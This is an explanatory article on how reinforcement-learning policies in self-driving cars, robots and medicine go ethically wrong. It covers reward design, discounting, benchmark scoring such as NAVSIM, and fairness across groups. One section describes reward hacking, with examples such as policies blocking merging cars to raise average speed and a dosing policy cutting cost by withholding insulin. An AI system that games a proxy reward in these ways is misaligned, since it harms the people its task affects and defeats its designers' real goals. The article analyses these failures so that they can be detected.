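# Ethical failures of reinforcement learning in self-driving cars, robotics and health care

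## What reinforcement learning is and three ways it goes ethically wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from numerical rewards, without being given the correct decision for each situation. The system tries actions, or learns from records of others' actions, and training makes it favour those that earned more reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, link the recent interest in the method to its success in training programs to play computer games at human level. Companies and researchers have also applied it to cars, robots and health care. In these fields, a poor decision can injure someone, and a system that does well on average can still treat some people badly or break the law.

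### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing and a person is standing at the kerb. The state is the system's description of the situation at one moment, here the car's speed, its distance from the crossing and where the person is. The actions are what the car can do next, here keep going or stop. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After each step, a reward function, which may be a formula or another learned model, scores that step. The return is the sum of those scores over the whole run, often with later scores counted for less.

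The standard theory models reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. This assumption is demanding, because the policy cannot respond to anything relevant that the state omits, such as that a person is a child looking the other way.

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

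$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t}\right]$$

Here τ is one run from start to finish, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by how likely each one is. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same discounted sum as a typical return for a stretch of driving.

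Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step lasts one second, the run lasts five seconds, and γ is 0.9. The car receives a reward of 1 for every second it moves, 0 for every second it stands still, and −100 for hitting the person. Driving straight through without incident earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. Waiting three seconds and then moving for two earns about 1.4. If the car drives straight through and the person steps out, the car hits them in the second step and the run ends with a total of 1 − 90 = −89.

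If the person has a 1% chance of stepping out, the expected return of driving through is 99% of 4.1 minus 1% of 89, or about 3.2. This is higher than the 1.4 from waiting, so a perfectly trained policy drives through. It would wait only if the chance rose above about 2.9%. Making the collision penalty ten times larger lowers that threshold to about 0.3%, but the car still drives through when the risk is below it.

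Discounting raises an ethical problem because it gives less weight to later harm. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives ten steps later counts as about 35. Harm that builds up slowly, such as kidney damage from a drug, can therefore count for much less than a small benefit today unless the designers choose γ and the length of a step with that harm in mind.

### Three ways to learn a policy

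Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, note that a driving policy often needs millions of interactions before it settles, and that unconstrained trial and error on a real road could cause collisions. Exploration, which means trying uncertain actions in order to learn from them, therefore has to happen somewhere harmless, such as a simulator. The other cars in the simulator must also react to the learning car, which they can't do if engineers merely replay a recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares using a recording to stepping into a video replay, and describes reactive simulation as essential for reinforcement learning.

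Driving policies can rank differently when the traffic around them reacts. On NAVSIM v1, a common research benchmark, the policy plans once from recorded observations and nothing in the scene responds. On Bench2Drive, it drives among simulated traffic that does respond. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, a research system called EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM v1 score, 94.9, but succeeds in only 40% of its Bench2Drive runs. Another system, AutoVLA, scores lower on NAVSIM v1 (89.1) but succeeds in 58% of its Bench2Drive runs.

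Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from records of past decisions instead of by trial and error. It suits settings where experiments are not allowed, but the records don't show the outcomes of actions that nobody took. If every driver in the records stopped for the person at the kerb, any value that training assigns to driving on is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy will favour driving on. Xu and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to regularise training so that it does not extrapolate to actions outside the data. Checking such a policy before use is also difficult, as the section on learning treatment decisions from patient records explains.

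In the third approach, engineers train the policy to copy expert drivers and then refine it by post-training, often with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why imitation alone falls short. First, small errors compound. A car slightly off the lane centre reaches positions that the experts never occupied, where the policy has few examples of how to recover, and the car may end up off the road. Second, imitation scores each predicted position by its distance from the expert's, so a smooth path and a jerky one can get the same score. Post-training adds a reward for the whole path and often a penalty, whose weight the designers choose, for departing too far from the imitation policy.

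That penalty preserves habits as well as competence. If many of the recorded drivers failed to give way at crossings, post-training starts from a policy that fails to give way, and a reward with no term for giving way provides no incentive to change it. The three approaches overlap in practice, since post-training can run in a simulator or on stored records.

### Where it is in use in 2026

Of the three fields, self-driving cars have the best-documented deployed product. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the driving system by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a second model, the Critic, evaluating the driving. A separate layer in the car then checks each path the system proposes. These are Waymo's accounts of its own product, and neither of the two posts gives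 the reward function, so an outsider cannot tell how training weighs a minute's delay against a near miss.

A simulator is not in itself evidence of reinforcement learning, because engineers also use simulators for testing and for producing examples to imitate. Waabi, a Canadian company, trains its system in a simulator before taking it to the road, according to Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), and its trucks in Texas still carry safety drivers. These facts do not show how the system learned its driving policy.

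The large body of driving research behind the products has mostly stayed in simulation. Yang and colleagues review dozens of post-trained policies and find only a handful with results from real vehicles, on platforms and measures too different to compare. The best Bench2Drive success rate in their collection is about 74%, so even that policy fails roughly one in four simulated runs. Readers can't assume that claims from this literature apply to the taxis.

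In robotics, reinforcement learning has reached products mainly as a way to control walking. Engineers train a controller in simulation, varying the friction and terrain so that it works in unexpected conditions, and then transfer it to the robot. Boston Dynamics, for example, has added a component trained this way to the walking controller of Spot, its commercial four-legged robot. The method is further from reaching products in robots that handle objects or work close to people in homes and hospitals. Much of their training is imitation, and reinforcement learning is used later to refine the results.

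Of the three fields, health care is the closest to the research stage. The best-known projects learn offline from intensive-care records, for instance how much fluid or blood-pressure medication to give a patient with sepsis, and they mostly produce published policies rather than bedside devices. Learning by trial and error on patients is acceptable only where a wrong choice would do little harm. Researchers have run trials of phone apps that learn when to send exercise reminders, where an error means an ignored message.

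Research on building ethics into these systems is even further from practical use. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that most of it used small artificial worlds, including grids with forbidden squares and a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Few teams used the same test environment. Most compared their method with a system that had no ethical component, so the results are little help in ranking the methods against each other, and even less in predicting how they would perform in a hospital.

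### Three failures

Decision dominance occurs when a policy favours one action, aim or group of recipients even when another choice would be right. If the designers of the car at the crossing set a huge penalty for collisions and almost no reward for progress, the trained policy may stop at every crossing, even an empty one, and stay there with an ambulance behind it. Choosing the same action most of the time is not in itself a fault, since keeping in lane on a clear motorway is correct nearly all the time.

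A policy can also have harmful or unequal consequences while its average improves. Suppose 10,000 people each use the crossing once, and 500 of them walk slowly or use a wheelchair. Under the old policy, everyone faces a risk of one near miss per 1,000 crossings, or 10 in total. A new policy halves the rate for the 9,500 faster walkers and raises it to 8 per 1,000 for the other 500, so the expected total falls to 8.75. If every near miss carries the same penalty and nothing else changes, the new policy has the higher expected return even though the slower group faces eight times its former risk.

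The failure in the worked example above is a departure from norms. A norm is a legal, ethical or social rule about what someone must, must not or may do in a given context. The policy that drives past the waiting person injures no one 99 times in 100. Where the law obliges drivers to give way to someone waiting, however, the policy breaks the law all 100 times, and counting injuries would miss nearly all of these violations.

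Each of these failures can occur without the others. A delivery robot that always takes the same corridor when a quicker one is free shows dominance without hurting anyone or breaking a rule. A dosing policy might vary its doses sensibly and stay within every guideline, yet do worse for patients with weak kidneys because the records contained few such patients. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction breaks a norm but harms no one.

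The three failures can also occur together, and one can cause another. A car that has settled on driving through whenever someone waits at the kerb neglects the option of stopping, breaks its duty to give way, and puts most of the danger on the people who take longest to cross. Fixing one failure can also cause a different one. For example, a heavier collision penalty may stop the car from driving past people but leave it stuck at empty crossings. An assessor therefore has to check for all three failures, even after finding and repairing one.

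Ordinary training does not correct any of this, because the policy receives only a score for what happened in the situations it trained on. If the reward has no term for giving way, then giving way changes the return only through side effects such as lost time, which counts against it. If no wheelchair user appears in the simulator, the policy's behaviour towards wheelchair users is a by-product of what it learned from other people, and further training on the same scenes will not test it. A gap can remain even where the reward is right. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a behaviour that the policy never tries, and that several common methods learn from the differences among a group of attempts, so they learn almost nothing from a group with nearly equal scores. More computing power raises the return without adding the missing term or the missing people.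 The reward checks in the next section are meant to find missing terms.

### Tracing an incident to the policy

When a car or robot with learned parts does something wrong, the learned policy is only one possible cause. The perception system may have given the policy false information, hand-written code may have overridden a sound decision, or a person may have given a bad instruction. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, has not yet determined the probable cause.

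An official description of a defect may not show whether reinforcement learning caused it. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Failure to recognise the zone is a perception fault. The wrong priorities might come from a reward function, but they might equally come from a rule an engineer wrote.

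A bad outcome may also involve no wrong decision. The NTSB recorded that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still struck a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. To blame the policy, an investigator would need to show that the student was in the sensors' view early enough for the car to brake sooner.

The evidence that would settle such a case is specific, and a buyer or regulator can ask for it before anything goes wrong:

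1. The exact software version in use, with the maker's statement of which parts learned by reinforcement learning and which did not.
2. Logs of the seconds before the incident, recording the state that perception delivered, the action that the policy proposed, and every change that code or a person made afterwards. An accurate state followed by a bad proposal, which the car then carried out unaltered, points to the policy.
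3. Repeated replays of the scene in a reactive simulator, with perception errors corrected and any human instruction reversed. If the failure persists, neither of those was necessary for it.
4. For a post-trained system, the same replays with the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. If the earlier version waits at the crossing and the later one drives on, the fault entered during post-training. Scoring both behaviours with the reward function then shows whether the reward favoured the wrong one.

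How much of this is possible depends on the system's design. Where a single network turns camera images directly into steering, there may be no separate record of what it detected, which makes the second item on the list much less useful. Waymo describes a design that keeps explicit records of objects and road layout between perception and planning, which makes the separation easier. But Waymo reports that its checking layer also uses reinforcement learning, so an unsafe path that reaches the road has passed through two components that may each have learned the wrong thing. Without the logs and the earlier versions, an investigator can establish that the driving system failed, but has no grounds for naming reinforcement learning as the cause.

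## Checking what the reward function asks for

An assessor can find many faults in a reward function before anyone trains a policy with it, using only the formula and some arithmetic. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) set out eight checks for such faults and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail, usually after writing to the authors for missing information. All 19 papers date from before 2022, so the findings show how researchers wrote rewards at that time. The checks still apply because they don't depend on the learning algorithm.

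### The eight checks

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks is faulty, while one that fails any of the last three may be.

1. Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result. This is called reward shaping, and designers use it to speed up learning, but it can change which policy is best. Thirteen of the 19 papers did it. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Designers should write down the true reward and the shaping reward separately, and use a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.
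2. Take two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculate the return of each. The better drive should have the higher return.
3. Find the level of risk at which a gamble and a safe alternative have the same expected return, and compare it with the risk that people accept.
4. Watch trained policies for repeated bad behaviour. Then calculate the return of a bad run, and of the same run with the bad part taken out. If the bad run scores higher, the reward has a loophole. A typical case is a car that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward over and over.
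5. List the results that matter and see which ones the reward omits. For driving, the list in Knox and colleagues includes progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. All ten rewards lacked at least one of these.
6. Look for two terms that count the same result. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car, so together they may give it more weight than anyone intended.
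7. Ask how the designers arrived at the numbers. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably. Such a reward may work only with the algorithm and the training time that the team happened to use.
8. Check that the documents give the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten papers gave all four.

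The conditions that end a run can matter as much as the reward itself. Knox and colleagues reproduce a city-driving reward from a 2019 paper led by Jianyu Chen. Every tenth of a second, the car gains up to 5 points for its speed, with the maximum at 5 metres per second, and loses 0.1 for the time taken. If it collides with something, it loses 10 points and the run ends. Otherwise the run lasts up to 50 seconds. A car that stays parked for the whole run is safer than one that crashes, but it finishes with −50. A car that hits something immediately finishes with about −10, because the crash stops the time penalty, and one that drives straight at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds before crashing finishes with about 970.

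### How large a crash penalty has to be

Knox and colleagues had enough detail on nine of the ten reward functions to compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

Ranking the two correctly is only a minimum requirement, because the penalty may still be far too small. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, a crash costs C points, and staying parked earns 0. A completed trip earns 10. A trip that crashes halfway earns 5 − C, so C has to be more than 5 before the crash even ranks below parking. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when

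$$10p+(1-p)(5-C)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{C-5}{10}.$$

The right-hand fraction is the number of completed trips per crash. Each completed trip covers 10 km and the crashed one covers 5, so the distance per crash is 10 × (C − 5)/10 + 5, or C kilometres. With a penalty of 100, driving therefore earns more reward than parking for any policy that crashes less than once per 100 km. The trip length cancels out, so the same rule holds for trips of any length. If the public would tolerate one crash per million kilometres, the penalty has to be a million.

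Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine rewards and compared the results with crash rates for US drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16–17-year-old would have scored higher by driving than by parking. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-road standards don't apply.

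The designers had a practical reason for small penalties. Suppose a policy crashes every 2 km at the start of training. On average it earns 1 − C/2 points per kilometre, so with C at 100 it loses 49 points per kilometre. At that level of skill, the car scores best by staying still, but then it gains no experience that would improve its driving.

Knox and colleagues propose keeping the true penalty at the level that real roads require and dealing with the learning problem separately. Engineers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves. With C at 1, the policy that crashes every 2 km gains half a point per kilometre by driving. Once it crashes only every 50 km, driving is still worthwhile with a penalty of 25. The lenient penalties do no lasting damage as long as training ends with the true one.

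The case for a lenient final penalty is weaker for policies that begin with imitation, because they already have a good starting point. But *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a reward that falls to zero after any serious violation, and reports that it can give training too little to learn from and make it unstable. A buyer should ask for the penalties at the start and end of training, and use the final one in the calculation.

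Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, which would avoid arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth a hypothetical $1, the reward function would favour driving whenever it caused fewer than one death per 11.6 million km. The assessor still has to compare this rate with the record of human drivers, because a reward function that uses an official value for a life can still permit too many deaths.

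The same kind of comparison can expose faults unrelated to crashes. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

### The NAVSIM score as a reward

Rewards in current use deserve the same scrutiny. NAVSIM began as a benchmark, but Yang and colleagues note that researchers now commonly use its scores directly as rewards in post-training. The paper that introduced it, *NAVSIM* (2024), gives the formula for a single scene:

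$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car is at any point too few seconds from a collision, assuming it keeps the same speed and direction. C, for comfort, depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits.

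Where the planner could have moved at least 5 metres, a parked car gets no points for progress and full marks for everything else, for a score of 7/12, or about 0.58. A collision with a road user scores 0, and one with a static object scores at most 0.5. A crash therefore scores lower than parking, which was not true under seven of the nine older rewards.

Driving can earn a higher expected score than parking even with frequent crashes. A perfect drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0, so driving scores higher on average unless more than 5 scenes in 12 end in a crash. Each scene lasts four seconds, so at 10 metres per second that threshold is roughly one crash every 76 metres.

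Parking is rarely a realistic option in moving traffic, so comparing two driving plans is a better test. A cautious plan that achieves 80% of the possible progress and full marks elsewhere scores 11/12. A faster plan with full progress scores 1 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it causes a collision. The faster plan has the higher expected score if its chance of a collision is below 1 in 12, or about 8% over four seconds. The TTC term removes some of these cases, since a plan that passes too close to another vehicle loses five of its twelve points. The term does little about a cyclist who swerves unexpectedly, because it projects only the car's path forward.

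The formula also omits several results that matter. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) took planned paths that followed the correct route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speed the same. It compared 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the score measures. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in score was about 0.00002. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fork where the car should bear right, but a car that safely goes straight on still gets a high score.

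The second version of NAVSIM fixes part of this. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its formula as

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times DDC\times TL\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,C+2\,EC}{16}$$

where DDC covers driving direction, TL traffic lights, LK lane keeping and EC a further measure of comfort. Under this formula, the faster plan in the example is worthwhile only if its chance of a collision is below about 6%. But a parked car now scores up to 11/16, or 0.69, because it also keeps its lane. Lane keeping rewards a way of driving, so it is a form of shaping and needs the justification that the first check asks for. Neither formula has a term for giving way at a crossing. The car from the earlier example could drive past the person waiting at the kerb and lose nothing, as long as it didn't hit them.

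The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from an existing planner and a 2023 competition. *NAVSIM* justifies them by reporting that the top three entries in its competition kept their places when all the weights were equal. This shows that the weights make little difference when ranking existing policies. It is weaker evidence about training, where the weights influence what a policy learns. Some teams also change the weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, the Qwen-Drive team used 6, 4 and 2 and added a reward for staying close to the recorded human path. An assessor therefore needs the actual training reward, because the description "trained on NAVSIM" does not identify it.

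Published averages of the separate parts are not enough for a check either. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that the parts are multiplied within each scene before the results are averaged, so multiplying the average parts gives a different number. The assessor should ask for scene-by-scene results.

The short window causes further problems. In the first version, the plan covers only four seconds and the recorded traffic doesn't react to it. If the car pulls out and would have forced a real driver to brake hard, the recorded driver doesn't brake, and the score doesn't measure the inconvenience or fright. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that its rules don't blame the car for being hit from behind, so the score gives the car little reason to consider traffic behind it. The score also leaves out anything that happens after four seconds, including how the car recovers from its own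 mistake.

The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on this test, just below EvaDrive, which fails most of its runs in reactive simulation. The two benchmarks use different roads and traffic, so the comparison can't show exactly what went wrong, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a system with a human-level score drives as well as a human.

### Why more training on a proxy can lower the true value

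A proxy reward, such as the NAVSIM score, is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Designers can't avoid using one in driving or medicine, but a policy can keep improving on the proxy after it has stopped improving on the real goal. Researchers call this reward hacking when the real result ends up worse.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how this can happen when a reward function leaves out something people care about. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on limited resources. Any resource that supports an omitted attribute could be used to raise an included one, so further optimisation keeps shifting resources to the included attributes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

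Their worked example is a content-recommendation system with four attributes, but the same arithmetic applies to a car. Suppose the reward covers speed and smoothness but omits giving way and leaving room for cyclists. Each attribute is a number from 0 upwards, the true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Training that starts from a considerate but slow policy might go as follows.

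| Stage of training | Speed and smoothness, each | Giving way and room for cyclists, each | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it began. A team that stopped checking midway would think training was going well.

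Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the unmentioned attributes to their minimum isn't always bad overall. It guarantees a large loss only if those attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for the loss. Their model assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy can rise no further, whereas real training often stops earlier. The result is a good reason to look for omitted attributes that compete with rewarded ones, but it can't be used to predict how much harm a particular car will do.

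A proxy can also go wrong in ways other than omission. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments by training a policy on each faulty reward and then measuring its performance on the true one. Some rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights. A traffic reward, for example, could count both commute time and acceleration but give too little weight to acceleration, and so to emissions. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one over too small an area. NAVSIM's four-second window resembles this last fault, except that it limits time rather than area.

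The same researchers also compared models of different sizes and found that a larger model could suddenly switch to a different kind of behaviour that scored well on the proxy reward but badly on the true one. A reward that seems harmless with a small model therefore needs testing again with a larger one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that makes the problem measurable. They start with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy R̃ is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward R across the states and actions that the base policy produces:

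$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right]=r>0$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. The definition excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen, and it gives a clear threshold for failure.

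One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. After training on speed alone, that correlation breaks down, and total commute time is longer than before training. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 cars are on a motorway and two are waiting to join. If the autonomous cars keep those two out, the 20 drive at 30 metres per second, and the average over all 22 is about 27. If the two join and everyone slows to 25, the average is 25. Blocking the entrance therefore gives a higher average speed, but the commute times of the two waiting drivers keep growing for as long as they are blocked.

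Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern when a policy controlled blood glucose in simulation. The proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone led to a lower true reward. Treatment cost is a plausible medical proxy that can fail in this way. In ordinary care, low cost tends to go with good health because patients with well-controlled glucose need fewer hospital visits. But a policy that minimises cost might save more by withholding insulin, especially if the resulting complications come after the simulation ends.

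A recent example from driving is ReCogDrive, a research planner trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score. Zhu and colleagues found that the second stage raised the smaller version's NAVSIM score from 0.863 to 0.905, while its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its compliance with driving direction from 0.980 to 0.967. A different planner, NoRD, improved on all of these measures, although it started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. Training on an incomplete score can worsen a policy's performance on what the score omits, but whether it does has to be measured for each policy.

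The gains can also depend on the controller assumed in the reward calculation. NAVSIM passes each plan through a simulated controller, which smooths out abrupt movements before scoring. Zhu and colleagues tested planners on 288 difficult scenes in which the policy replanned every half second, once with that controller and once with the car following its plans exactly. Reinforcement learning cut the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 without it. ReCogDrive's gains also reversed without the controller, but NoRD's did not. The cause is still uncertain. A buyer can check whether the gains hold by repeating the tests with the controller that the actual vehicle uses.

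One remedy is the post-training penalty described earlier, which keeps the trained policy close to the base policy. It usually compares the actions that the two policies would choose, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. A one-degree difference in steering is a small change in action, but after a few seconds it can put the car in a ditch, and their measure includes that change in where the car ends up. They prove that a penalty of this kind guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the proxy and the true reward are more strongly correlated. In their simulations, training with this penalty earned more true reward than training on the proxy alone. However, engineers need some measurement of the true reward to know how strong the correlation is.

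Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead favour having people revise the reward at intervals as they see its effects. This is compatible with the warning about trial-and-error design, because Knox and colleagues accept a change when watching a policy has taught the designers something about what good driving means. They object to changes that merely help an algorithm reach a satisfactory result. A team that adds a term for wrong-way driving after seeing it happen is making the kind of change they accept.

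### Side effects and the time horizon

A side effect is a change that the policy causes in something the reward function doesn't measure. If a hospital robot earns points only for fast deliveries, taking a shortcut through a ward at night doesn't lower its reward, however many patients it wakes. Designers can add a penalty for noise, but they can't list everything that a robot might disturb.

A general penalty for changing the surroundings avoids the need for a complete list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports the idea, since any gain on the proxy is a real gain if everything else stays the same. But the penalty needs a definition of change, and a bad definition can discourage useful actions such as opening a door or moving a chair out of a patient's way. Knox and colleagues warn that the penalty can cause the same problems as reward shaping, so the assessor should check it in the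 same way.

Some side effects come from what designers leave out of what the policy can observe. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors cover only the road surface, so pedestrians have to avoid it. Other effects appear only when there are many such systems. If most cars on a road learn to minimise their own travel time, they could crowd out human drivers, and a test of a single car would not reveal this. Lambert and colleagues propose keeping a document called a Reward Report for each system, which states what the reward optimises and whom it may affect. It includes a log of later changes, so people can add effects nobody foresaw.

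A reward function's time horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts consequences, determines which harms it includes. Lambert and colleagues note that a car told to minimise travel time will behave differently depending on whether its task is to stay in a lane, get through a junction or cross a city. Suppose the light is green but the traffic beyond the junction has stopped. If the car drives into the junction, it gains 10 metres in the next four seconds, but twenty seconds later the light has changed and the car is blocking a bus and an ambulance. A reward function with a four-second horizon would count the 10 metres but not the obstruction.

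A discount factor also sets a horizon, and its effect depends on the length of a time step. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues reproduce used a factor of 0.99, but the steps ranged from a tenth of a second to two seconds. At that factor, a harm 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full weight if each step lasts a tenth of a second (300 steps), and 86% if each lasts two seconds (15 steps). Readers therefore need both the discount factor and the step length to work out how much future harm matters.

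A longer horizon makes it harder to determine during training which of many earlier actions led to a bad result. In medicine, the harm may come months after the last recorded decision, beyond any practical horizon. Designers can instead base the reward or penalty on an early sign, such as a blood test that shows declining kidney function. Because that sign is itself a proxy, they should first find out whether a policy could improve the test result while the patient's kidneys continued to fail.

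## Measuring who bears the harm

A complete reward function does not prevent the problem in the earlier near-miss example, where the average improved while a smaller group fared worse. Suppose a system affects 9,000 people in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority group, and the reward is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Under policy A, the chance of a good outcome is 80% for the majority and 50% for the minority. Under policy B, the chances are 79% and 58%.

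Training compares the averages over everyone:

$$J(A)=0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.50=0.770,\qquad J(B)=0.9\times0.79+0.1\times0.58=0.769$$

Compared with policy B, policy A produces 90 more good outcomes for the majority and 80 fewer for the minority, a net gain of 10 among 10,000 people. An algorithm that maximizes total good outcomes would therefore select A, even though A lowers the minority's chance of a good outcome by eight percentage points.

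The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are the groups' shares of the training runs. With these shares, a one-point gain for the majority outweighs any loss of less than nine points for the minority. For a group that appears in 1% of runs, the limit is 99 points. A heavier penalty for bad outcomes doesn't help, because it multiplies both groups' scores by the same factor and leaves A ahead of B.

To find such trades, an assessor needs separate results for each group, and the results must describe what happened to the people affected. A driving return includes the car's progress and its passengers' comfort, so it could be the same on runs with adult and child pedestrians even if the children had more near misses. Small groups also need enough test runs for a reliable estimate, as the section on testing discusses.

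### Three fairness criteria

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) surveys more than half a dozen definitions of fairness for such systems. Three criteria show how much the choice of definition matters. In the formulas, J_g(π) is the average outcome of group g under policy π.

Equal group returns require every pair of groups to do about equally well, where ε is the largest gap that the designers will accept:

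$$|J_g(\pi)-J_h(\pi)|\le\varepsilon$$

Maximin, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, selects the policy whose worst-off group does best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;J_g(\pi)$$

The third criterion is a welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst off. One version, the generalised Gini function, divides the population into n equal parts, sorts their outcomes from worst to best, and gives the largest weights to the lowest outcomes:

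$$W(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i,\qquad v_1\le\dots\le v_n,\quad w_1\ge\dots\ge w_n$$

Equal weights produce the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on v₁ produces maximin. The table adds two policies, C and D, which treat everyone alike. In its last column, the worst-off tenth of the population has a weight of 0.2, and the other nine tenths share the remaining 0.8 equally.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average | Gap | Worst-off group | Weighted welfare |
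|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.770 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.740 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.769 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.748 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 |

If only A and B are available, all three criteria favour B, although both would exceed a gap limit of 0.1. With all four available, the average favours A, weighted welfare favours B and maximin favours C. A test for equal group returns can't distinguish C from D, even though D is worse for everyone. Choosing C over B, as maximin requires, gives the minority 20 more good outcomes per 10,000 people and the majority 1,710 fewer.

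Somebody has to choose the weights in the welfare function, but B scores highest across a wide range of them. B scores higher than A once the weight on the worst-off tenth exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11, which is barely more than its equal share of 0.10. C scores higher than B only when that weight exceeds about 0.90.

Designers can't add any of these criteria to the reward as an ordinary per-step term, because each depends on averages over many runs. Training has to track each group's return and adjust the groups' weights as the policy changes. A buyer should also ask what the fairness applies to. Reuel and Ma describe work that applies the generalised Gini function to a single system's objectives instead of to people, so a "fair" driving policy might only balance speed against comfort.

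### Fair decisions that add up to unfair results

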